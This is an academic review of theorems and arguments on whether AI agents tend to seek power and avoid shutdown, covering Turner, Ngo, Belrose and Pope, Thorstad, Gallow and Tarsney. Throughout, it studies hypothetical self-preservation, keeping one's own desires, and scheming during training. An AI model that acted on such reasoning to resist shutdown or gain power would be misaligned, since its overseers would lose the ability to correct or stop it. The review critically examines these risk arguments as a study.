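In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner disputes the assumption that a trained agent's goal is its reward function. Many reinforcement learning algorithms use reward to decide how to adjust a network's parameters after an action. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the processing that led up to the act, such as recognizing trash and grasping it. The robot was not computing anything about the button, so there is no button-related processing to strengthen.

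One might object that training selects for agents that earn high reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training equally favors agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects.

Turner allows for exceptions, such as value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table of each state's value. It passes a large reward back from state to state until the policy heads for that reward from anywhere. But a real robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner thinks such guarantees have no bearing on real agents. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the environment.

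The proofs still hold, but rearranging a reward function rearranges a training signal, and nobody knows whether the agent's goals would be rearranged in the same way. The essay also relies on instrumental convergence at one point. Turner argues that a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press its own button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about something else, and that the same holds for most goals an agent might have learned.

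### Are idealized agents worth studying?

Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal agents in an online exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be absurdly complex and take infinite computing power to find. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the computer game StarCraft, but could still predict that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

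Turner answered by comparing the simplification to a physicist's model of a cow as a sphere, which is inaccurate but lets the physicist ask which differences from real cows matter. Ngo replied that some simplifications can't be fixed. He gave the example of a model that works only if the cow has infinite weight. Such a model actually predicts that the cow swallows the hill, though it may seem to predict that the cow rolls down it.

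Turner then tried to separate good uses of the theory from bad ones. If the laws of physics granted godlike powers to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions, nearly every optimal agent would perform it, but a real agent would be unlikely to find it. Turner argued that shutdown is different because a reasonably intelligent agent can see that most goals are better served if it keeps running.

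This does not answer Ngo's other objection, that agents act on the goals they have learned, which may look nothing like a sample of reward functions. For instance, neural networks might readily learn to follow rules but rarely learn to plan toward outcomes. Turner agreed that this mattered but doubted that the theory was doing any harm.

In a later comment, Turner told Ngo that failing to listen had been "a serious error". Turner still found the theorems interesting, but as results about the utility functions an agent uses internally for planning. Elsewhere, Turner wrote of having misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers.

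Applying the theorems to a network's internal goals requires different evidence from applying them to its reward function. Developers write the reward function and know what it depends on, but the outcomes that a network represents internally are much harder to identify. Someone would have to find those outcomes, show that the network chooses plans by the outcomes' utility, and show that swapping the utilities of two outcomes would change which plan it chooses.

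### The problem of measure

Even then, the theorems would not show how likely each goal is. An orbit count gives every rearrangement of a reward function the same weight, whereas designers and training favor some over others. The probability that a real agent avoids shutdown is therefore a sum of unequal weights, and the theorems put a lower limit on the number of those weights but not on their size.

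Turner and colleagues discuss this in the 2021 paper, writing that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But people do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues add that it may still be hard to find members of an orbit that don't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the count, because a small part of an orbit can be easy to find if the designers know where it is.

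The theorems also cover probability distributions over reward functions, but their conclusion then concerns the distribution's whole orbit, so putting in a realistic distribution does not give a conclusion about that distribution alone. Suppose the designers of the eight-state environment are 90% likely to give the terminal state the highest reward. This distribution favors shutdown, which is consistent with the theorems. They imply only that, among its relabeled versions, those that favor shutdown do not outnumber those that favor staying on. The relabeled versions describe other designers, such as ones who are 90% likely to give the upper left state the highest reward.

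Turner offered a partial answer in a post about the 2021 results. Suppose that simpler reward functions are more likely, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Adding a few instructions that swap the states turns a program for a reward function that favors shutdown into a program for one that favors staying on. If the extra instructions take c bits, the functions that favor staying on have at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability of those that favor shutdown.

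This means the simple goals can't all be safe. It is a very weak forecast, because with c = 20 the guaranteed ratio is about one in a million. Turner considers the bound extremely loose, since many different swaps would work and some power-seeking functions are themselves simple.

A count also depends on what the goals are about. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of three steps, and one of the buttons kills it if pressed at the first step. In the model, a dead agent can keep pressing buttons, but nothing happens.

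| What the utility depends on | Histories after dying | Histories after surviving | How often dying is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent sees and every button it presses | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| Only what the agent sees | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |

In the last column, each history's utility is assumed to be an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. In the second row, a living agent is assumed to see something different after each press. Turner found that the first result extends to every deterministic environment, where instrumental convergence disappears if utilities can depend on the agent's own actions in this way.

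### Belrose and Pope on counting arguments

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), by Belrose and Pope, is the best-known attack on this style of reasoning, but it responds to the researcher Joe Carlsmith's work on scheming rather than to the power-seeking theorems. A scheming AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own ends later. Carlsmith discusses one argument that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to find one.

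Belrose and Pope apply the same kind of argument to a case where its conclusion is false. In the experiment they use, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has more than 430 million digits, and the share of them that add even half of the remaining pairs correctly is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If counting functions were a good guide, the network should have failed on new pairs, but networks trained on this problem do generalize.

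Belrose and Pope show that networks can represent the bad functions by citing an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though many such bad solutions were nearby.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favor some. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For a die, one could assign equal probability to each of the six faces or to every orientation in space, but a die almost never comes to rest on a corner. Some philosophers would restrict the principle to variables that explain the others. Counting goals would then be legitimate only if an AI had a "goal slot", a separate component whose contents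 could be replaced while the rest of the system kept working. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a component, because a network that specializes in its task usually does better than one built from reusable parts.

This bears directly on Turner's later reading of the theorems, because a system with a goal slot can be retargeted by changing its internal goal, while a system without one may have no internal parameter to permute. The objection has less force against Turner and Tadepalli's results about training processes, because developers can change a reward function and train again whether or not the trained network has a goal slot.

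Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit internal objective may not be enough to make a system seek power. They imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for N operation plans and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a malpractice lawsuit. As N grows, they expect the system to pick odd plans that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than plans to blackmail the administrators.

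This planner resembles Turner and Tadepalli's best-of-k rule, except that its options come from a language model that generates some far more often than others. The planner's choice therefore depends on more than expected utility, and Theorem A.13 does not cover it.

### Replies to Belrose and Pope

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes these arguments as starting from a space with many more Xs than Ys and concluding that X is much more likely "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". On this view a count is a starting point, and evidence about training can override it. Carlsmith's preferred version, the "hazy" counting argument, holds that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled". He welcomed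 the criticism and called for more work on the theoretical arguments.

One commenter replied that networks generalize today because researchers worked hard to prevent overfitting. Before researchers found those solutions, the commenter argued, it was right to expect overfitting, and nobody has yet found the solutions to scheming. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it also implies that counting functions does not give the probability that training will produce them, since the right training method made an extremely rare kind of function the normal result.

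Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, agreed that counting functions is invalid. He said his own arguments had always counted parameter settings or used a formal preference for short programs. Counting parameter settings is more promising, because one function may correspond to far more settings than another, and some evidence suggests that training tends to find functions that correspond to many settings. Turner, who sided with Belrose and Pope, agreed that this count is more promising, but said nobody understands the space of settings well enough to say how much of it leads to scheming.

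For the power-seeking theorems, the corresponding question would be how many parameter settings lead a network to avoid shutdown. Permuting a reward function does not answer it, because two goals that differ only by a swap of states may result from very different numbers of parameter settings.

### Thorstad's challenges

Thorstad approaches the theorems as part of a longer argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. The paper of 2026 presents three challenges, while Thorstad's paper of 2024 had presented five:

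| Challenge in 2024 | What becomes of it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Premise shifting: the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument needs | Kept |
| The wise fool problem: the agents are clever enough to defeat humanity, but the models of their minds are very simple | No longer a separate challenge |
| Designer neutrality: the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agents | Largely absorbed into a new challenge, motivational inertness |
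| Threat durability: designers might easily remove the threat | Kept |
| Amorality: the agents have little moral understanding or motivation | Largely absorbed into motivational inertness |

The earlier paper also applies its challenges to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. The later one focuses on the 2021 theorems and adds a critique of informal arguments.

Premise shifting concerns *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, Thorstad's name for the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain values so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems most naturally support a different claim, that an agent already pursuing such an outcome would resist being switched off. This would help explain why people could not stop a dangerous agent, but it is not a reason to think that one will arise.

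Turner and colleagues try to close the gap with their conjecture that optimal agents accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad considers the argument that an agent might take resources to keep its options open, but replies that an agent could want options without wanting them enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow for the point that disempowering people could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* examines the instrumental convergence thesis with decision theory.

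The other way is to say that the theorems already show agents seeking power. But POWER is the ability to achieve goals in general. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise counts information and cognitive enhancement as ways to increase it. An agent could seek power in this sense to save the whales. The 2021 paper acknowledges much of this by leaving open when POWER-seeking would disempower anyone else.

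### Dreamland as a specialization

Threat durability is the challenge behind Dreamland, the closed network of harmless states that Thorstad puts in place of the shutdown state. Thorstad asks for a large network, but three states are enough if the agent can move between any two of them and can also stay in any of them. Proposition 6.9 then applies to the choice between entering Dreamland and going right:

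1. **A copy.** Swap the right entrance with the dream state where the agent arrives, and swap the upper right and lower right states with the other two dream states. All six visit distributions on the right turn into ones that are available in Dreamland, with the same timing.
2. **No return.** An agent that goes right can never get back to the start.
3. **No other way in.** The agent can reach the states on either side only by choosing that side at the start.
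4. **An extra option.** The agent can stay forever in the dream state where it arrives, but it can't stay in the right entrance.

For most reward distributions, entering Dreamland therefore leads to at least as much POWER as going right and is at least as likely to be optimal, at every discount rate. This specialization is correct, and each condition has been checked.

It is sounder than the shutdown example it replaces. Thorstad presents the preference for the rooms over a single shutdown state as holding at every discount rate below 1, but the agent can settle in the shutdown state after one step and needs two to reach a place in either room where it can stay. Suppose one of the eight states has a reward of 0 and the rest have 1. At any discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1, two reward functions in this orbit make shutting down optimal and going left suboptimal, while only one does the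 reverse.

For average reward, timing doesn't matter, and the single shutdown state causes no difficulty. With independent uniform rewards, the size of Dreamland then determines the result:

| Number of dream states | How often entering Dreamland is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary shutdown) | 24% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 97% |

The calculation is correct in every row, but it can give opposite results for a machine that only counts sheep, depending on whether someone describes the machine's idleness as one state or a hundred.

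Turner had already answered a similar objection from a commenter, who claimed that POWER depends on arbitrary modeling choices. Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* that those choices are not arbitrary. *MDPs are not subjective* considers the suggestion that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man might correspond to "5 googolplex" states. Turner agrees that optimal policies would then tend to die immediately. But the suggestion is a false claim about how a particular agent encodes its situation and which reward functions its designers could specify.

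This is a good answer for an agent whose inputs are known. If no reward function the designers could specify distinguishes between the dream states, a hundred of them count as one, and the figure returns to 24%. But the claim that shutdown is a single state is equally empirical. An agent might care about what happens to the world after it is off, and it could then leave behind many different worlds by switching itself off at different times. Also, if the theorems concern internal goals, as Turner later came to think, nobody chose the encoding that matters.

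Dreamland would be hard to build because the agent must be unable to affect anything outside it, and nothing outside may interrupt it. A real computer that counts sheep needs electricity, and if the program values its dreams, it may have a reason to protect the supply. Designers would have to check that the real system met both conditions.

### An agent that values shutdown

The new challenge, motivational inertness, concerns how an orbit relates to any particular agent. Thorstad gives the eight-state environment the rewards (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), with 3 for the terminal state, 2 for each of the two inner states on the left, 1 for each of the two on the right, and 0 for the start and both entrances. An agent with these rewards shuts itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent go right, and swapping it with one of the 2s makes the agent go left.

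The orbit has 8!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 1,680 members, because three of the rewards are 0, two are 2 and two are 1. For average reward, they divide as follows:

| Reward of the terminal state | Members | Shutdown strictly best | Shutdown tied for best | Something else better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 420 | 108 | 122 | 190 |
| 1 | 420 | 3 | 27 | 390 |
| 0 | 630 | 0 | 0 | 630 |
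| **Total** | **1,680** | **321** | **149** | **1,210** |

Shutdown is strictly best in 321 of the 1,680 members, or about 19%, and something else is strictly better in 72%. These percentages describe the environment and this set of eight rewards. Thorstad's agent is certain to shut down, so the 19% is not its probability of doing so.

Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to connect the count to behavior is to say that the agent was lucky. Slightly different training could have given it another reward function in the orbit, and under most of those it would avoid shutdown. But whether the agent was lucky depends on how it was trained. The designers imagined earlier, who give the terminal state the highest reward 90% of the time, would make shutdown strictly best about 91% of the time if they assigned rewards at random in the remaining cases.

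Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. Helping her is worth 1 to Thorstad, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her are worth −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values among the four actions, 18 make a crime the best option. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making Thorstad any more dangerous.

The comparison assumes that an AI learns values about as reliably as a decent person does. In support, Thorstad reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to cure cancer faster, which it refused to do. A refusal in conversation is weak evidence about how a system would act with real power. Thorstad also discusses systems that learned the wrong goal, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect the keys, and argues that such failures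 should become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. The theorems neither support nor contradict this prediction about training.

### The dispute over Amodei's doubts

In 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expressed broader doubts about theoretical arguments for power-seeking. He wrote that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof. One hidden assumption of their argument, he said, is that an AI model must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complex.

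A critic replied that instrumental convergence is a fact about the world, not about any particular AI, and that it helps explain economics, biology and computer security. The critic also argued that a system that never comes to seek power won't be powerful enough to do what its builders want.

Another participant defended Amodei's position with the example of a programming agent. The agent may understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a piece of software. But if training has shaped it to write code rather than to maximize the probability that the code gets written, it will just write the code.

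The critic and the defender could both accept every power-seeking theorem. The critic is discussing which plans would work (Thorstad's *Goal Realization*), and the defender is discussing which plans an agent would act on (*Goal Pursuit*). The theorems connect these claims only by assuming that the agent's decision procedure responds to the goal in the required way, and the programming agent may not have such a procedure.

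The critic also expects that even if one developer builds a powerful system that doesn't seek power, someone else could, with relatively little extra effort, build a stronger one that does. If so, that is a reason to give power-seeking goals extra weight. An orbit count cannot justify that weight, which would have to rest on evidence about what developers build and which systems outcompete others.

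## 2024 to 2025: the claim restated in decision theory

Some philosophers object to the setting of the power-seeking theorems as well as to the counting. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, but most of the theorems assume an agent that collects a discounted sum of rewards in a particular kind of environment. Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that results with such assumptions give the thesis only limited support. For example, no assignment of rewards to rooms can express a robot's goal of visiting every room exactly once, unless the states also record where the robot has been.

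This complaint fits the 2021 theorems better than Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem A.13, which already allows any utility function over outcomes. But neither paper works out what we can expect of an agent's choices in general when we don't know its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and Tarsney do this with decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its desires and beliefs. Both assume the agent maximizes expected utility.

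### Gallow's agent with random desires

Gallow starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence does not incline an agent toward any particular desires. Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires would therefore be a random sample from all possible desires. The model has three parts:

- A *world* W is a complete way things could turn out, and there are finitely many of them.
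- A desire function assigns each world a number D(W), which is higher the better the world satisfies the agent.
- Each act A gives every world a probability P_A(W). The act's expected utility is the sum of D(W) × P_A(W) over all worlds.

"Random" means that the values D(W) are independent across worlds and that each is distributed symmetrically around the same mean μ.

Worlds also include what the agent itself did, so two different acts never lead to the same world. If an agent cares only about which prize it gets and can pick any prize directly, a lottery over the prizes is never better than all of them. With worlds defined this way, an agent can also care how it got the prize, and it might prefer the lottery to all of them. Gallow proves that in a choice among n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 1/4 for three acts.

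Given any two acts, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, because the difference between their expected utilities is symmetric around zero. That difference is a weighted sum of independent desires, each symmetric around μ, and the weights sum to zero. Biases can therefore appear only when the agent has more than two acts or plans to choose from, and Gallow finds three such biases.

One bias is toward acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble averages over many worlds, so it tends to stay near μ. The utility of a certain outcome varies more, so that outcome is more often the best option and more often the worst. If desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of P_A(W)². With one certain act and two coin tosses, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about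 32%. Even if the two gambles spread their probability over countless worlds, the certain act would be best at most 50% of the time.

Another bias favors keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It compares one world in which its desires changed with the better of two worlds in which they stayed the same. If the values of all three worlds come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

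The last bias favors acts that allow more choices later. In Gallow's example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes, the first is the best with probability 1/5, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

### More options, but not more safety

The bias toward later choices resembles the 2021 results about keeping options open, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias toward survival, resources or power over others. An act can allow many later choices without guaranteeing any of them. Suppose an agent can stop safely or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death, and if it survives, it can stop or play one more round. With normally distributed desires, it plays at least once about 64% of the time. This is because playing opens up two plans (stopping after one round or playing again), while stopping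 at the start is only one, and nothing in the model makes worlds in which the agent dies worse than the others.

Removing people could close off later choices that involve them, and it could leave a lot to chance, because their response would be hard to predict. Gallow adds that a bias toward an act need not make the act likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either.

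Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Thorstad draws from this the broader lesson that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about the agents.

A commenter on Gallow's 2023 draft thought that the model left out the most important cases, and proposed an environment described by a thousand numbers. An agent edits these numbers over a million steps and can invest early in technology that makes its edits more powerful. Gallow replied that more plans would include the investment, but that those plans might leave more to chance, and said he had "no idea" which bias would be stronger. The commenter then removed chance from the example and pointed out that the even odds apply to pairs of complete plans. In any pair, each plan can be equally likely to be the better one, even if nearly all the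 best plans begin with the investment.

The logical point is correct, but whether the investment is worthwhile depends on how the agent's desires for similar worlds are related. Suppose an agent has ten steps to change a number that starts at 0, and cares only about the final value. At each step it can raise or lower the number by 0.01, or leave it alone. Or it can spend the first step on technology that makes the remaining nine edits ten times larger.

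| How desirable each final value is | How often investing is strictly best |
|---|---|
| Independent of every other value | 16 times in 37 |
| Steadily rising or steadily falling | Always |

Technology spreads out the values the agent can reach but doesn't increase their number. The agent can reach 16 values only with technology, 18 only without it, and 3 either way. A wider range is an advantage when neighboring values are about equally good, but Gallow's independence condition rules out that similarity. Other commenters on the draft objected to the condition because worlds that share many features should often be similarly desirable.

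### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney represents situations as decision trees, which branch at the agent's choices and at chance events and end in outcomes. The agent selects a lottery over those outcomes by adopting a strategy. At any point in the tree, an expected utility maximizer cares only about which lotteries are available from there.

A random agent has a utility function, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, that comes from a probability distribution with three properties:

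- **Symmetric.** Every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any rearrangement of it.
- **Regular.** Every region of the space of utility functions that has positive volume has positive probability.
- **Almost surely non-uniform.** The probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero, because an agent with such a utility function would have no goals.

Tarsney's symmetry conditions allow agents that like almost every outcome and agents that like almost none, so utilities need not be balanced around an average, as they are in Gallow's model. Utilities also need not be independent.

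A way of ranking situations is *weakly* convergent if a random agent that chooses between two ranked situations is at least as likely to choose the higher one as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every distribution that has the three properties.

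### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries and makes this precise in four ways. Here T is the more powerful situation and S the less powerful one.

| Kind of power | Condition | Convergence according to Tarsney |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | T offers every lottery in S | Weak; strict if T also offers others |
| Interiority | Every lottery in S lies strictly inside the set T offers | Absolute |
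| Permuted inclusion | T offers a relabeled version of every lottery in S | Weak, but not strict even if T also offers others |
| Permuted interiority | A relabeled version of S lies strictly inside the set T offers | Strict |

When T includes S, the weak result follows because whatever is best in S is also available in T. Now suppose T offers an extra lottery. The agent can randomize between strategies, so any mixture of available lotteries is also available. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees that some utility function ranks the extra lottery above everything in S. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and by regularity they have positive probability. Some agents therefore strictly prefer T, none strictly prefer S, and the rest are indifferent and toss a coin.

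Interiority means that T expands the agent's options in every direction. Suppose S gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while T lets the agent raise any one of them to 3/5 and leaves 1/5 for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes can do better in T by shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent will also take some risk to reach T. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, S is worth 0.5 and T is worth 0.7, so the agent would accept up to a 2/7 chance of getting the worst outcome instead of T.

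These results are elementary. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, just as birthday candles are trivially useful if they cost nothing. Tarsney replies that simple results can still be informative, and applies them to several of the older instrumental goals. A surviving agent can usually imitate a dead one by doing nothing, so survival offers at least the lotteries that death does. An agent with free information can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power might add options without removing any. Tarsney acknowledges that all three arguments are idealized, and that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion because most close off some possibilities.

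### Relabeling the outcomes

Permuted inclusion covers more cases because it ignores which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. As in the orbit theorems, a relabeled copy counts as equally powerful. But extra lotteries no longer guarantee a strict preference, as Tarsney shows with a choice between going up and going down:

| Option | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
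| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the only lottery available by going up into the first of the two available by going down, so going down gives strictly more power in this sense. Let u₁ and u₂ be the utilities of outcomes 1 and 2. The expected utility of going up exceeds that of the first lottery by (u₁ − u₂)/6 and that of the second by (u₁ − u₂)/3. The agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely. The second lottery is better than going up only for agents that would go down even without it.

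Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Some agents are indifferent between S and its relabeled copy. If the copy lies strictly inside T, these agents strictly prefer T to both, and so do nearby agents that slightly prefer S to the copy. This breaks the tie in favor of T. Convergence is still not absolute, because an agent with a strong enough preference for the outcomes that S favors will choose S.

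The results for both permuted relations need a restriction that Tarsney's definitions omit. Suppose lottery X gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and lottery Y gives them 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Moving each probability one place along turns X into Y, so the definition counts them as equally powerful, and the results imply that a random agent is equally likely to choose either. But the agent prefers X exactly when outcome 1 has a higher utility than the average of the other two. Suppose the distribution over utility functions divides 99% of its probability equally among the six ways of assigning utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 to the outcomes, and spreads the rest evenly over all utility functions. This distribution meets all three conditions, yet the agent chooses X about two thirds of the time.

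The proof assumes that a set of lotteries is as likely to beat its relabeled copy as the copy is to beat it. This is true if the relabeling only swaps outcomes in pairs, because repeating it restores the original. Turner and colleagues build this requirement into their definition of a copy, and Thorstad keeps it when restating their theorems. With the same restriction, Tarsney's results hold, but equal power is no longer transitive. X and Y become incomparable even though two successive swaps lead from X to Y and each preserves power. The "most" claims of 2021 also held only for pairs.

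### Why no ranking is complete

Tarsney proves that no convergent ranking can compare every pair of situations. In the proof, an agent chooses between two kinds of control over the outcomes. With a veto, it removes one outcome and the others become equally likely. With a boost, it makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. For three outcomes, the expected utilities are:

| Utilities of the outcomes | Veto (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Boost (3/5, 1/5, 1/5) |
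|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers a veto, which protects it from the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers a boost to the chance of the one good outcome. A distribution that meets all three conditions can concentrate almost entirely around either type, which means the probability of choosing the veto can be close to 1 or 0. So neither "veto above boost" nor "boost above veto" is convergent, and the same construction works for any larger number of outcomes.

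This rules out every numerical measure of power that depends only on the available lotteries. One measure Tarsney considers is the average, over all sets of outcomes, of the highest probability the agent can give each set. The veto scores about 0.69 on this measure and the boost 0.65, but agents that are hard to please still choose the boost.

More information about the goals can settle the comparison. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the veto is better when the middle outcome is worth more than 1/3. With independent uniform utilities, the veto is better two thirds of the time. The cleaning robot's 70 to 50 split had a similar cause.

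### Near absolute power

Tarsney expects the incompleteness to matter less for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer prefers any other situation to having absolute power, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. If an agent's best outcome is worth 1 and it can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.95, its position is worth at least 0.95.

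The prediction also depends on the agent's chance of success and on what it would give up by trying. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the utility of not trying is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent with a 90% chance of success then tries in 90% of cases, and an agent with a 10% chance tries in 10% of cases. Tarsney leaves this kind of calculation to future work because it needs a well-motivated distribution of goals. If future agents live among many others, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life, the results may be of little use for predicting what they do.

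An agent can have absolute power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power probably limits another's, but Tarsney does not prove a theorem about this.

### From orbits to decision trees

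A symmetric distribution gives every member of an orbit the same weight, so the orbit count becomes a probability. Turner and colleagues left those weights open, and Tarsney sets them equal by stipulating ignorance about the agent's goals. The permutation argument is much the same, but it now allows any utility function over final outcomes and applies to any finite decision tree.

Suppose the cleaning robot's final outcomes are Off, the kitchen and the study. Swapping Off with the kitchen turns the only outcome available at the switch into one of the outcomes beyond the hallway, so a random agent is at least as likely to enter the hallway as to switch off. This argument doesn't involve the discount rate or the length of the route, which kept the 2021 theorems from applying.

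At γ = 0.5, the hallway's reward still affects the value of going to a room but not the value of switching off. Even if every arrangement of rewards among the five states is equally likely, the utilities of the three outcomes are not symmetric, and switching off can be optimal in 70 of the 120 arrangements. Anyone using Tarsney's result has to justify symmetry among final outcomes, whereas the earlier theorems permuted the rewards of states.

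With its blanks marked, and with relabelings restricted to swaps, the weak result has this form:

> The agent's possible final outcomes are **[1]**, and its goals come from a source **[2]** that treats those outcomes symmetrically. It chooses between the situations **[3]** T and S. If the swap **[4]** turns every lottery available in S into one available in T, the agent is at least as likely to choose T as S.

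This schema is easier to apply to an invented case, because nobody has to match visit times or check the routes back to the starting state, but it is probably harder to apply to a named system. The user would have to list the final outcomes relevant to the system's goal, work out every lottery its strategies could produce, and show that its training favors none of the outcomes over the others. The last condition is especially implausible for a system trained for a purpose. If the user knows the system's actual goal, calculating the best choice directly is more informative than applying the theorem.

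Plain inclusion is the most promising case, since it needs no swap and its weak form holds for every utility function. Suppose a program can accept extra disk space for free and leave it unused. Every lottery available if it refuses is then also available if it accepts, so an expected-utility maximizer never has a reason to refuse, whatever its goal. Checking this would require showing that the disk space is free and has no side effects, and that the program chooses by expected utility.

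Neither Gallow nor Tarsney applies the results to a named system. Gallow's prize game and Tarsney's lotteries are invented cases whose conditions a reader can check, so they are grade 3. The remarks about survival, information and resources are informal arguments, so they are grade 2. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems have random goals, and Gallow calls for empirical work on which desires, if any, such systems are likely to have.

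## 2022 to 2026: who has specialized the theorems

Gallow and Tarsney proved new results but did not apply the older theorems. Many other researchers cite the power-seeking theorems, and some of them run experiments on shutdown and instrumental goals in language models, where specializing the theorems would be most useful.

### A tally of fifteen papers

Searches for work on power-seeking, instrumental convergence and shutdown found 15 papers that cite, discuss or use the theorems of 2021, 2022 or 2023, including the three theorem papers. This is an incomplete convenience sample that leaves out online posts and papers whose citation of the theorems is unconfirmed. Each paper counts once, at the highest grade it reaches. Turner's dissertation does not count separately because it contains the same studies as the papers, and Thorstad's 2024 and 2026 papers on power-seeking theorems count as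 one.

| Grade of use | Papers by the theorems' authors | Papers by others |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cited only | 1 | 9 |
| 2. Applied by informal argument | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Applied with conditions checked | 2 | 0 |
| 4. Prediction tested by experiment | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **4** | **11** |

A larger search would probably add mostly to the first row. Someone who had specialized a theorem would likely mention it in the title or abstract, where searches find it easily, while a passing citation can be anywhere in a paper. The zeros are therefore probably not an accident of the sample, though they don't prove that no such work exists.

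Five papers go beyond citation:

- Turner and colleagues check the conditions for their eight-state environment and argue informally about Pac-Man, a vase and three rooms.
- Turner and Tadepalli check them for a three-outcome Pac-Man and, given some assumptions about the game, for a maximizer in Montezuma's Revenge.
- Krakovna and Kramar argue that a general class of trained agents meets the conditions of Theorem 3.6. Their only named case, CoinRun, is an informal illustration, so the paper counts at grade 2.
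- Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland.
- Thorstad uses the albino snake to argue that the 2023 theorem ignores what an agent has learned.

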